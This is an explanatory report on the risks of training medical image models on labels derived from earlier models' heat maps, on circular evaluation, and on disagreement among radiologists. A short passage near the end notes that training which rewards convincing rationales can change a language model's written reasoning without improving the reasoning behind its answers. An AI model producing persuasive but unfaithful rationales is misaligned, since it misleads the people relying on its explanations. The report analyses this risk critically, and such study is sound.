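# Risks of using a model's own explanations to supervise later models

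## How a model's explanations become training data

Developers train most medical image models by collecting images such as X-rays, having people label each one with an answer, and adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. Labelling is expensive and takes experts' time, so developers also take labels from existing models, including from those models' explanations. An explanation is an output meant to show why a model gave an answer. For image models, it is usually a heat map, an overlay meant to mark the regions that most influenced the prediction. For language models, it is a rationale, the written reasoning that comes with an answer. Either can differ from the real cause of the answer, and this matters more when a second model learns from the explanation.

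Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, called a pleural effusion. A classifier that scores the whole film for each possible finding, without marking where the finding is, gives effusion a high score. Software then computes a heat map for that score. The developer picks a cutoff and labels pixels hotter than the cutoff as fluid and the rest as not fluid, producing a mask. The developer uses thousands of these masks to train a second network to outline effusions, then tests it against other masks made from the same classifier's heat maps. The network's outlines match the test masks closely, but no one has checked that the outlined areas contain fluid.

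*CheXseg* (Gadgil, Endo and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier's explanations to train a second network, but tested that network against human outlines. The classifier had learned from CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled by software that scans radiologists' reports. Its heat maps were converted into masks, which were used to train the second network to draw outlines. The test set was 500 X-rays that radiologists had outlined by hand. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, training on the model-made masks alone gave 0.156 at best, and training on a small set of expert outlines gave 0.246. Training on both, with about nine in ten images coming from the expert set, gave 0.270. The heat-map masks were therefore a poor substitute for expert outlines, but adding them improved the results. Only a test independent of the classifier could show this. If the networks had been scored against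 the classifier's masks, the one trained on those masks alone might well have scored highest, even though it was the weakest against the radiologists' outlines.

The method is attractive because hand-drawn outlines are much scarcer than labels. CheXpert had labels for hundreds of thousands of films, but Gadgil and colleagues had only 200 hand-outlined ones for training and validation. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, describe expert annotation as "exorbitantly expensive" in many cases. The experts are also scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. Time they spend drawing outlines for software developers is time they can't spend treating patients.

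The same method is used on images other than chest X-rays. *Toward Efficient Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation Using Only Low-Magnification Histopathological Images* (2026) applies it to tissue slides, turning a classifier's activation maps into masks and training a second network on them. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) uses a fine-tuned segmentation model to label an entire training set, then trains a new network from scratch with those labels as ground truth.

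### The stages, and what can go wrong at each

The teacher is the model that produces the labels, and the successor is the later model that learns from them or is tested on them. The process also includes several other steps.

| Stage | In the effusion example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Radiologists, or software scanning their reports, record which films show fluid | The radiologist misses the fluid, or sees it and leaves it out of the report |
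| Teacher | A classifier learns from those labels | It learns a shortcut that happens to accompany fluid in the training films |
| Explanation | Software computes a heat map for the classifier's score | The map marks the wrong place, or a believable place for a wrong answer |
| Model-made label | A cutoff turns the map into a mask | The cutoff trims the edge of the fluid or takes in part of the heart |
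| Human review | A radiologist accepts, corrects or rejects the mask | Seeing the mask sways the radiologist |
| Successor | An outlining network learns from the masks | It learns the teacher's mistakes along with the anatomy |
| Test | The developer compares the successor's outlines with a reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct | The reference standard contains the same mistakes |
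| Next round | The successor labels films for a third model | Surviving mistakes enter the new training set with nothing to distinguish them |

A teacher model can score well while relying on the wrong features. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from two hospitals. The classifier exploited the difference in how common pneumonia was at each hospital instead of learning the visual signs of the disease. Masks made from such a classifier's heat maps could easily outline whatever features identified the hospital.

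The heat map is also less independent of the classifier's score than it looks. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out an identity for a common design of image network, in which the final layer takes a weighted sum of averaged image features. If M is the value of the full activation map at each point of an H-by-W grid, z the classifier's score for a finding and b a fixed offset, then the sum of M over the grid equals HW(z − b). The heat map is the positive part of M, so it shows how the evidence that produced the score is distributed over the image. This adds information about where the evidence lies, but not about whether the finding is really there. When the classifier wrongly reports an effusion, the map still gives it a location, and in their data that location was usually as anatomically plausible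 as it was for a correct report.

Cutting the heat map into a mask adds further errors. *FMaMIL* (2025) warns that these masks "often contain noise" that can mislead the model learning from them. As training proceeds, its method brings the new model's predictions into the labels, favoring them over the heat map wherever the model is confident. This may well clean up ragged edges, but it doesn't correct confident mistakes.

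Human review should catch the remaining errors, but reviewers rarely start without some idea of the answer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a related problem called diagnostic review bias, in which a reader who knows that a test came back positive may search the images harder for signs of disease.

*Self-training for cross-centre coronary vessel segmentation in X-ray angiography* (2026) tries to keep a model's omissions out of the next round of training. The study trains a model to trace heart arteries, and one version takes its second-round labels from the first-round model. The original human labels, from a dataset named ARCADE, leave out some vessels, so the training procedure ignores the pixels where the first model most likely missed a vessel. Labelling them as background "would reproduce the incomplete labelling of ARCADE".

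That precaution depends on knowing where a label came from, and this information is quickly lost. *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* trains on CheXmask, a public collection of lung and heart outlines, which it describes as "professionally annotated" and uses as ground truth, although a segmentation model drew the outlines. The paper's next sentence mentions automated models and checks by radiologists, but anyone who reads only the first description will think people drew the outlines. In *CLARiTy* (2025), the "ground-truth segmentation maps" for chest X-rays also start as a segmentation model's output. A radiologist's role was to specify which of the model's anatomical regions each disease could occupy.

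### Showing, training and testing

Explanations have different uses, and much confusion comes from ignoring this. An explanation shown to a person is supposed to warn them when the model may be wrong. For example, a doctor who sees a heat map highlighting the wrong area should discount the model's answer. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can provide this warning, using two classifiers trained at one American hospital and run on X-rays from that hospital and from sites in California and Hanoi. With the better classifier, the map's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% when other radiologists marked the spot. Combining the model's confidence with a measure of how much the map concentrated on the chest improved error detection by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study didn't have doctors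 read the heat maps, so it is evidence about what information the maps contain, not how people would use them.

Heat maps can still be useful as training labels. Maps too poor to warn about one patient may, over thousands of films, teach a network roughly where fluid collects, and the gain from 0.246 to 0.270 in *CheXseg* suggests that something like this happens. Random errors can partly cancel in training. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* even shows images where the model-made mask seems to follow thin structures and boundaries better than the original human annotation.

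Every error in a test's answer key causes some answer to be scored wrongly. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI with radiologists' reports on 3,316 CT scans for clots in the arteries of the lung. The AI and the report agreed on 3,221 scans, and the researchers accepted the shared answer as true. Two readers reviewed the other 95 scans with the AI's output and the report in front of them. By this answer key, the AI detected 96.8% of clots and the reports 91.6%. But a clot that both missed was scored as a correct "no clot" for both. The researchers reply that shared errors would not change the outcome of the comparison. That is fair when the question is which missed more, but counting each shared miss would lower the 96.8% figure. The answer key in this case included the AI's verdicts rather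 than its explanations, but a mask cut from a heat map would enter it in the same way.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Kulkarni and colleagues give a table that can be used for most of the measures in this field. Of 100 films, 10 show disease and 90 do not. A model flags 15 films, 5 that show disease and 10 that do not.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 5 out of 10, or 0.50. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it doesn't flag, here 80 out of 90, or 0.89. The model's accuracy is 0.85 even though it misses half the diseased cases, and a model that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.90.

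Suppose the same table describes two radiologists reading 100 films, one calling 10 positive and the other 15. They agree on 85 films, but most films are normal, and two people who mostly answer "normal" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pe is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, so kappa is 0.07/0.22, or 0.32. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each radiologist had called about half the films positive, the same 85 agreements would have given a kappa of about 0.70. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn against comparing kappa values between studies in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

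Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The two radiologists' 200 pooled readings include 175 negatives and 25 positives, so two readings drawn at random would differ about 22% of the time. The radiologists differed on 15% of films, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, again 0.32. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha can handle any number of readers and missing readings. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) chose it in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* because a different mix of radiologists had read each film. They point out that even findings with an alpha of about 0.3 had raw agreement above 70%, so a low alpha does not mean that readers disagree about most films.

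Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two masks overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If two 100-pixel masks share 50 pixels, they cover 150 in total, so their IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. For masks of that size, the IoU of 0.156 in *CheXseg* corresponds to about 27 shared pixels, and the 0.270 to about 43.

All of these numbers compare one set of answers with another, so they can't show that either set is right. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) make this point about dental X-rays in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*. They examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation at the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the reference standard was either a human reading of the same image or of unclear origin. Sensitivity measured against a human reading is the chance that the model finds the disease the reader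 found, which equals the chance of finding disease only if the reader found all of it. One family of products had a sensitivity of 92.3% against two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% against specialists reading three-dimensional scans without seeing the AI's output. The two evaluations also differed in size, patients and design, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the reference standard.

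### Circularity and amplification

Circularity means checking a model against answers that depend on that model or on a close relative. The classic form is incorporation bias, which Pavlou and colleagues define as the test under study forming part of its own reference standard. This inflates measured sensitivity and specificity. In most of the dental studies, the fault was instead that the model and the human reader looked at the same picture, so both missed any lesion it did not show. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no case of a model's output entering the human labels. Hiding the model's output from the reader prevents incorporation bias, but only information from outside the picture can reveal what the picture leaves out.

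Amplification occurs when an error grows from one model generation to the next. Suppose a teacher misses 10 of every 100 effusions, and a successor trained on its masks misses the same 10. The successor's sensitivity is 100% when measured against the teacher's masks but 90% when measured against the actual fluid. This is circularity without amplification, because the score is wrong but the error has not grown. If the successor misses those 10 and 4 more, the error has been amplified. Its sensitivity measured against the teacher's masks would still be 96%, but an audit sample (randomly chosen films that radiologists label without seeing either model's output) could reveal the true 86%.

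The circular test is just as misleading when the successor improves on its teacher. If the successor finds 4 of the 10 effusions its teacher missed, the answer key counts all four as false alarms, which lowers the successor's score. A developer who picks models by that score will reject the better model.

### What radiology can and cannot stand in for

Radiologists have an unusually long record of examining the readings they use as reference standards. Geijer and colleagues trace studies of disagreement between readers back to the 1940s, and explain that such studies flourished in radiology because several people can review one image far more easily than they can examine one patient. A later CT scan, laboratory test or biopsy can sometimes correct the original reading, but Duggan and colleagues note that for many findings the chest X-ray reading is the only practical reference standard.

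Language models now have their own version of the pipeline, in which models write training data and grade other models' work. The parallel is sometimes very close. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, the language model Claude graded AI-written radiology reports against reference reports, and two radiologists who had not seen its grades scored 18 of the 82 pairs. The paper notes that this checks the grading of one text against another and "does not establish ground truth against the underlying MRI images".

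In other respects, the comparison between heat maps and rationales is only an analogy. A fixed formula computes a heat map from the network's internal values, so training the map to please a reviewer means changing the network itself. A rationale is text that the model generates, and training that rewards convincing rationales can change the text without improving the reasoning behind the answer. The tasks also differ. Another scan can often settle whether a patient has an effusion, but no comparable test shows whether a research plan is sound or a piece of advice is good. An error rate measured on chest films therefore cannot serve as an estimate for models that judge plans or advice.

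## How much expert readers disagree about the same image

The pipeline starts with human labels, and radiologists disagree about those labels. To measure how much, Duggan and colleagues had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays from hospitals in five Indian cities. The six came from a pool of nine US board-certified radiologists and worked as two panels of three that did not confer with each other. The study had no CT scans to check which readings were correct, so it measures whether a second panel of experts would give the same X-rays the same labels.

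Krippendorff's alpha between two individual radiologists, one from each panel, was 0.18 for nodules (small round spots in the lung) and 0.51 for both fractures and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Duggan and colleagues then tried three ways of combining a panel's readings. Under majority vote, a finding counts as present if at least two of the three readers marked it. Under maximum sensitivity, one reader's mark is enough. Under discussion, the readers saw each other's anonymous labels and comments and relabelled the film, for up to two rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. The table gives the alpha between the two individuals and between the two panels under each method.

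| Finding | Two individuals | Majority vote | Maximum sensitivity | Discussion | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a patch where something has replaced air) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Classification |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Threshold |
| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | Threshold |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Detection |
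| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 | All three |
| Pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Partly detection |

Majority voting produced higher agreement than single readers for every finding, but agreement was still only 0.30 for edema and 0.37 for nodules. Two developers who each paid three radiologists to label these films for edema would still end up with quite different training sets. Discussion helped a lot with edema and fractures but hardly at all with opacity and pneumothorax. For nodules, it did slightly worse than a plain vote. One panel had begun answering "hedge" where it might have answered "absent", and the analysis counted a hedge as present.

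Discussion is much better at resolving disagreements within a panel than at bringing two panels into agreement. Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements, but afterwards the second panel was still more sensitive than the first on every finding except fractures. On one film, some readers noticed a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and others didn't. After discussion, one panel decided that it was there and the other that it wasn't. A developer who had hired only one of those panels would have received a settled answer, with no sign that another panel would disagree.

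Kulkarni and colleagues cite work by Majkowska and colleagues in which discussion raised consensus on chest X-rays from 41.8% to 96.8%. That near-perfect figure measures agreement among the people who took part in the discussion. Only a second panel can show whether other experts would have reached the same conclusions.

### Why readers disagree, and when more readers help

Duggan and colleagues sort disagreements into three kinds. In a detection disagreement, one reader notices something that another overlooks. In a threshold disagreement, both readers see it but differ on whether it is real or pronounced enough to count. In a classification disagreement, both agree that something is abnormal but give it different names.

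Adding readers can correct detection errors. In one typical film, individual readers missed a broken rib and quickly accepted it once a colleague had pointed it out. The first panel ended up marking every disputed fracture as "present". But extra readers help only if the method of combining their readings gives weight to a fracture that only one of them noticed. Suppose each radiologist has a 30% chance of noticing a faint fracture, independently of the others. A majority of three will notice it only 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16%. If one sighting is enough, three readers catch it 66% of the time and five catch it 83%. Duggan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since maximum sensitivity gave the best agreement for fractures. Accepting a single sighting also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly marks 2% of healthy films, three readers together will wrongly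 mark about 6%.

A more flexible method weights each reader's vote by how reliable that reader is. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a probabilistic approach by Raykar and colleagues, which estimates the unknown true answer from several radiologists' labels and did better than majority voting. As an invented example, suppose 10% of films show a fracture, and each of three readers finds 60% of fractures and wrongly reports one on 1% of healthy films. One reader reports a fracture and the other two don't. The odds of a fracture start at 1 to 9. The positive reading multiplies them by 0.60/0.01, or 60, and each negative reading multiplies them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. The film therefore has a 52% chance of showing a fracture, though a majority vote would label it healthy. This calculation assumes that readers make their mistakes independently, which is often false.

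Threshold disagreements are harder to fix. If half of all radiologists would call a film edema and half would call it normal, the majority verdict is a matter of chance however many of them vote. Duggan and colleagues suggest agreeing on clear definitions beforehand. They had already narrowed the definition to edema that was at least moderate, because early data showed so much disagreement between "mild" and "none", but individual readers still reached an alpha of only 0.23. Measurable thresholds work better. On one film, most of a panel had called the heart normal until the dissenting reader measured its width against the width of the chest and convinced the others.

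Experts also disagree when they have reference images to compare against. In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis* (Moyo, Chuturgoon and colleagues, 2026), three specialist physicians graded 576 chest X-rays of Zimbabwean gold miners for dust disease. All three had at least 15 years' experience and compared each film with the International Labour Organization's standard images, which run from category 0 (no disease) to category 3. The overall kappa was 0.52 for whether disease was present. For category 1, the earliest disease, it was between 0.09 and 0.22, depending on the pair of readers. One reader put 78 films in category 1 that another put in category 0. When the three readings fell in different categories, the study adopted the grade given by the one reader with a formal certificate in the method. That rule is reasonable, but it means that one person's threshold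 decides the grade when the readers' thresholds differ.

The clearest evidence that readers still disagree after a second look comes from CT scans. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes a public collection of 1,018 scans, each read by four radiologists. Each radiologist first marked nodules alone, then went through the scan again with the other three's marks in view. Seeing other people's marks can make readers agree more, as seeing a model's output can, but much disagreement remained. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, 928 (35%) were marked that way by all four and 777 (29%) by only one.

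Each reader had seen the others' marks, so Armato and colleagues interpret a lone mark as a decision by the other three that the lesion was not a nodule. Some of the disagreement was only about size. If a mark for a smaller nodule also counts as agreement, all four readers agreed on 1,547 of the lesions, or 58%. The remaining disagreement was about what counts as a nodule, a term the organizers had deliberately left undefined because they doubted that it refers to a single kind of thing.

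Readers who classify a finding differently can often resolve the disagreement through discussion, though they don't always settle on a single answer. In Duggan and colleagues' first panel, readers were split between airspace opacity and edema on 51 films. After discussion, the panel called 20 of them opacity, 11 edema, 15 both and 5 neither. The researchers say such findings may require another type of scan.

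Agreement also depends on how the label is worded. *CheXthought* (2026) analyzed 22,712 chest X-rays that at least two people had read. It found a kappa of only 0.23 for "Pleural Other", a category that covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining. Readers tended to name the specific problem and leave the broader category unmarked. The researchers concluded that ambiguous definitions caused more disagreement in their data than rare findings did. Readers can also agree less on diagnoses than on descriptions. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, agreement on whether a child's film was consistent with tuberculosis was about 0.3 (on a scale that works much like kappa), against more than 0.6 for one type of opacity on the same films. But agreement on most of the other signs was also poor, so asking for descriptions does not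 reliably solve the problem.

It is less clear how much expertise helps. *CheXthought* found only a modest gap in consistency between second-year trainees and senior doctors. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (2026) found a large gap between institutions. On a standard scale for grading lung-screening CT scans, a specialist chest radiologist agreed with readings from a major referral hospital at a kappa of 0.82, and with those from smaller hospitals at 0.28. The sample was only 60 scans, but labels collected from one kind of hospital may reflect that hospital's grading habits.

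### Labels taken from written reports

Most large chest X-ray collections, including CheXpert, take their training labels from written reports rather than panels. This adds another gap, between what a radiologist can see on a film and what they choose to write down.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists' labels for images and reports from 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote was the reference. Another radiologist labelled the closing summary of each report, called the impression, without seeing the images. Across eight findings, the average kappa between the two sets of labels was between 0.31, if every finding the report called uncertain is counted as a mismatch, and 0.43, if every one is counted as a match.

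Jain and colleagues had a radiologist go through the mismatches, and they give four reasons for them:

- **Labelling rules.** The report reader had instructions to mark only the most specific finding. Someone who marked an enlarged heart therefore left the broader category, a widened central chest, blank. That category alone produced 223 films that were positive on the image and negative on the report.
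- **Clinical history.** Radiologists writing reports often had earlier films to compare. They wrote phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema" about traces too faint for someone looking at a single film to call.
- **Missing sections.** A radiologist may describe a finding in the body of the report and leave it out of the impression.
- **Ordinary noise.** People make mistakes, and they draw the line in different places.

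The headline figure overstates how much the doctors disagreed, because the first reason has nothing to do with medicine. Excluding the widened central chest finding, the average kappa rises to between 0.36 and 0.48, which is still low. On films where clinical history made the difference, the report may well be closer to the truth than the reference, because its author knew more about the patient.

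Leaving out a section of a report can considerably change the labels drawn from it. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels from the body and the impression of the same report. The average kappa across four findings was 0.31, even though the same radiologist had written both sections.

*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) found even less overlap for some findings. One group of radiologists labelled 1,000 chest X-ray studies from the images, and another group labelled the same studies from the reports. The image readers found 121 enlarged hearts and the report readers found 37, with only about 13 in common. The image readers also found more than twice as many foreign bodies and medical devices. The report readers found more cases of consolidation, where fluid or other material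 fills part of the lung, with 257 compared to 143 for the image readers.

Olatunji and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to findings that don't require action. A doctor who orders an X-ray to check for pneumonia doesn't need to be told that the patient has a catheter or age-related wear in the spine. A good report can leave these out, but the labels extracted from it will then be wrong, since software usually treats an unmentioned finding as absent. The software also makes errors of its own, such as extracting 240 enlarged hearts from the same reports in which radiologists found 37.

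### Using a vision model to correct report labels

Jain and colleagues also built a system to close the gap, an early example of one model supervising another. Rule-based software first labels the CheXpert reports, and a vision model learns to predict those labels from the matching X-rays. The vision model then scores the X-rays in a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, for 14 findings, and a language model learns to predict those scores from the accompanying reports. Finally, a simple statistical formula (logistic regression) converts the language model's 14 outputs into a yes or no for each finding. The finished system, VisualCheXbert, uses only the report to estimate what a radiologist would have seen on the X-ray.

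Jain and colleagues tested VisualCheXbert against the five radiologists' image labels, which came from outside the chain. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. VisualCheXbert averaged 0.68, the rule-based software at the start of the chain averaged 0.54, and the radiologist reading the reports scored between 0.47 and 0.56. The model-made labels therefore matched the image readers' labels more closely than a human expert's labels did. This is possible because the vision model takes the film itself as input. After training on films whose reports mention an enlarged heart, it can give a high score to a film that shows one even if the report doesn't mention it.

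But the vision model accounts for only part of the gain. When Jain and colleagues applied the final statistical step directly to the rule-based software's labels, without a vision model, the result was 0.65. The system taught by the vision model reached 0.61 when simple cutoffs replaced that step. They also fitted the statistical step on the same 500 test studies, predicting each one from the other 499, so it could learn the labelling conventions of the radiologists who set the reference. Nearly half of the average gain over the software came from the widened central chest, where the labelling rules had caused most of the trouble. On pleural effusion, the system did no better than the software.

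### When experts almost always agree

*Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict all this. It compared labels from reports with the majority vote of three radiologists who looked at the images. The two sets of labels agreed on 98.4% of 1,344 films, with a kappa of 0.967. Even the software's labels, before correction, reached a kappa of 0.939.

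Olatunji and colleagues also asked whether a film is normal or abnormal, but got a very different result. Their image and report labels matched on 567 of 1,000 studies. The image readers called 73% of the studies abnormal and the report readers 68%, so chance alone would produce about 583 matches. The kappa is −0.04, which means there was no agreement beyond chance.

Different definitions of "normal" probably explain much of the difference. Tang and colleagues counted a film as normal if it showed only medical devices or healed rib fractures. Olatunji and colleagues' image readers marked these findings as abnormal, and reporting doctors tended to leave them out. Olatunji and colleagues also chose a deliberately challenging set of films, in which most reports mentioned something abnormal. Tang and colleagues used text-mining to pick a roughly even mix of normal and abnormal films, which may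 have favored films with clear-cut reports. Asking only whether a film is normal or abnormal also hides disagreements about classification, because a reader who sees pneumonia and a reader who sees edema will both answer "abnormal".

The 0.967 is therefore good evidence that report labels can train a model to separate clearly normal films from clearly abnormal ones, but it provides little evidence about whether they can train a model to name or outline a particular finding.

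Breast screening shows how much the mix of cases can inflate agreement between readers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data on 401,682 women in England. Between 2012 and 2014, two readers independently assessed each woman's mammograms and decided whether to recall her for more tests. They agreed on 93.6% of women at first screenings and 97.2% at later ones, but most of that agreement concerned women whom neither reader would recall. Among women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both did so 48% of the time at first screenings and 46% at later ones. Kappa was 0.62 for both first and later screenings, though Quinn and colleagues argue that it is the wrong measure when recalls are so rare.

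Their data also show that two readers can agree and both be wrong. Of the women at their first screening, 1,279 had a cancer diagnosis by the end of their next screening. Both readers had cleared 461 of these women, compared with the roughly 217 expected if their decisions on the 1,279 had been unrelated. Not all 461 were errors, since some of the cancers had probably not yet appeared. But when a cancer is faint enough for one reader to miss, the other is likely to miss it too, and if both do, no method of combining their answers will recover it.

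### What a single label leaves out

Five radiologists read the 500 CheXpert test studies, and their majority vote labelled 153 as showing atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that all five saw atelectasis in 32 studies and none saw it in 200. They disagreed on the other 268, more than half the set. The majority label doesn't record this disagreement, so a three-to-two vote for atelectasis produces the same label as a unanimous one.

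Reference standards can also leave out doubtful cases altogether. For *Ran Score* (2026), six chest radiologists labelled 450 radiology reports, and a label needed at least four votes. The researchers excluded uncertain cases, reasoning that in practice doubt leads to more tests rather than a firm diagnosis. This makes the reference standard cleaner, but a model is then not tested on the cases that doctors find hardest. For the lung nodules, the developer has to choose a training target, which Armato and colleagues point out could be anything from the 928 lesions that all four radiologists marked to the 2,669 that at least one did. A network trained on the smaller set learns to treat as background a lesion that three of the four radiologists marked.

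Disagreement that follows a pattern damages a teacher more than random disagreement, which partly cancels in training and leaves the teacher with a middling score that reflects real doubt. Image readers saw an enlarged heart on 151 of the CheXpert test films, but 101 of those films were negative according to the report. Jain and colleagues explain that in intensive care, where patients have one X-ray after another, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed in a way that matters. A teacher trained on such reports will learn that a large heart in an intensive care patient is usually not a finding, because it can't tell from the labels whether the heart was healthy or the doctor saw no reason to mention it.

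## Turning heat maps into labels and masks

Weakly supervised segmentation means training a network to outline regions of an image without hand-drawn outlines, for example by using masks made from a classifier's heat maps. *CheXseg*, by Gadgil and colleagues, describes each step of the method.

### From a yes-or-no label to an outline

The developer first trains a classifier on whole films. The classifier passes each film through layers of filters, the last of which produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the film contains a particular pattern. The classifier combines the patterns into a score for each finding. Its training includes no information about which part of the film a label refers to.

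Grad-CAM, a popular method for making heat maps, then estimates how much each pattern contributed to the score:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the classifier's score for one finding, Aₖ(i, j) is the kth feature map's value at grid position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) measures how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. Averaging it over the grid gives αₖ, the weight of the kth feature map. The second line multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, and ReLU replaces any negative total with zero.

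Suppose haze has a weight of 0.5 and normal lung markings have a weight of −0.2. A position with haze at 4 and markings at 3 gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A position with no haze and markings at 5 gets −1, which becomes 0. The map therefore shows only evidence in favor of the finding. In the common network design that Chapagai and colleagues analyzed, Grad-CAM's map is theirs multiplied by a constant, so it too only spreads the score over the image.

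Next, software enlarges the map to the size of the film and applies a cutoff. Gadgil and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each finding by maximizing the map's overlap with existing outlines, which requires at least a few outlines. Otsu's method needs none because it picks the cutoff that best divides the pixels into a bright group and a dark group.

The resulting blob rarely follows an edge in the image, so Gadgil and colleagues also tried refining it with an inter-pixel relation network, or IRNet. For each pixel, IRNet predicts an arrow pointing to the center of the pixel's region, which helps separate patches that the heat map has merged. It also predicts a boundary score for each pixel. The affinity between two pixels is 1 minus the highest boundary score on the straight line between them, and heat spreads more easily between pixels with higher affinity. If the highest score is 0.9,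 the affinity is 0.1 and little heat spreads.

IRNet learns all this from the heat map. During training, it treats pixels above 0.3 as part of the finding and pixels below 0.05 as background. It can therefore refine an outline, but it has no independent information about whether the outline surrounds disease. If the hottest pixels lie on the heart, successful refinement will outline the heart more precisely, even if the disease is elsewhere.

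Finally, the developer trains a segmentation network on the masks. Refining the masks with IRNet first had mixed results in *CheXseg*. When the segmentation network started from the weights of a CheXpert classifier, refinement raised its overlap with radiologists' outlines from 0.142 to 0.156. When it started from weights learned on everyday photographs, refinement lowered the overlap from 0.139 to 0.124.

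### Why a good explanation can be a bad mask

A heat map is meant to show what the classifier used, while a mask has to show where the disease is. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) illustrates the difference with a map that highlights only a bird's belly. The map may accurately show how the classifier recognized the species, but as a mask it labels the head, wings and tail as background. Similarly, a classifier might recognize an effusion from one blunted corner of the lung and ignore the rest of the fluid.

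Developers can train the classifier to use more of the object, which should produce fuller masks. But this also changes how the classifier reaches its decisions, so the resulting map explains a different model from the original. Somani and Prasad note that the classifier may also lose some accuracy.

A faithful explanation is even less suitable as a mask when the classifier is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show an effusion, and a classifier flags 90 of those 100 along with 90 healthy films. Even if every heat map shows exactly what the classifier relied on, half of the 180 masks will outline fluid that isn't there. The 10 missed effusions will produce no masks, so if those films enter the training set, they will serve as examples of chests without fluid.

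A developer who already has a label for each film can discard the masks from films labelled healthy. That removes the 90 false masks if the labels are correct, but labels taken from reports are often wrong. When a report omits an enlarged heart, this filter discards a mask that may have been right.

A map that falls outside the lungs is a bad sign, but a map in a sensible place doesn't show that the disease is present. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, the maps for false findings usually looked just as plausible as those for correct ones. Shahi and Bagale (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network*, use Grad-CAM maps to locate pneumonia without pixel labels, and they take the maps' focus on relevant lung regions as confirmation that the approach works.

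### How well heat maps locate disease

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough comparison of heat maps with radiologists. The researchers tested seven ways of making heat maps on ten findings, using 668 CheXpert films from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings, and their overlap with the reference provided a human benchmark that accounts for differences between radiologists' outlines.

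All seven methods located disease significantly less well than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them. In a preprint from July 2022, Saporta and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM's average IoU was 26.6% below the radiologists'. The largest gap was for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on atelectasis and, by 56.1%, on consolidation. The journal version, published that October, revised some figures, including the average gap and the lead on consolidation, but kept the overall conclusion.

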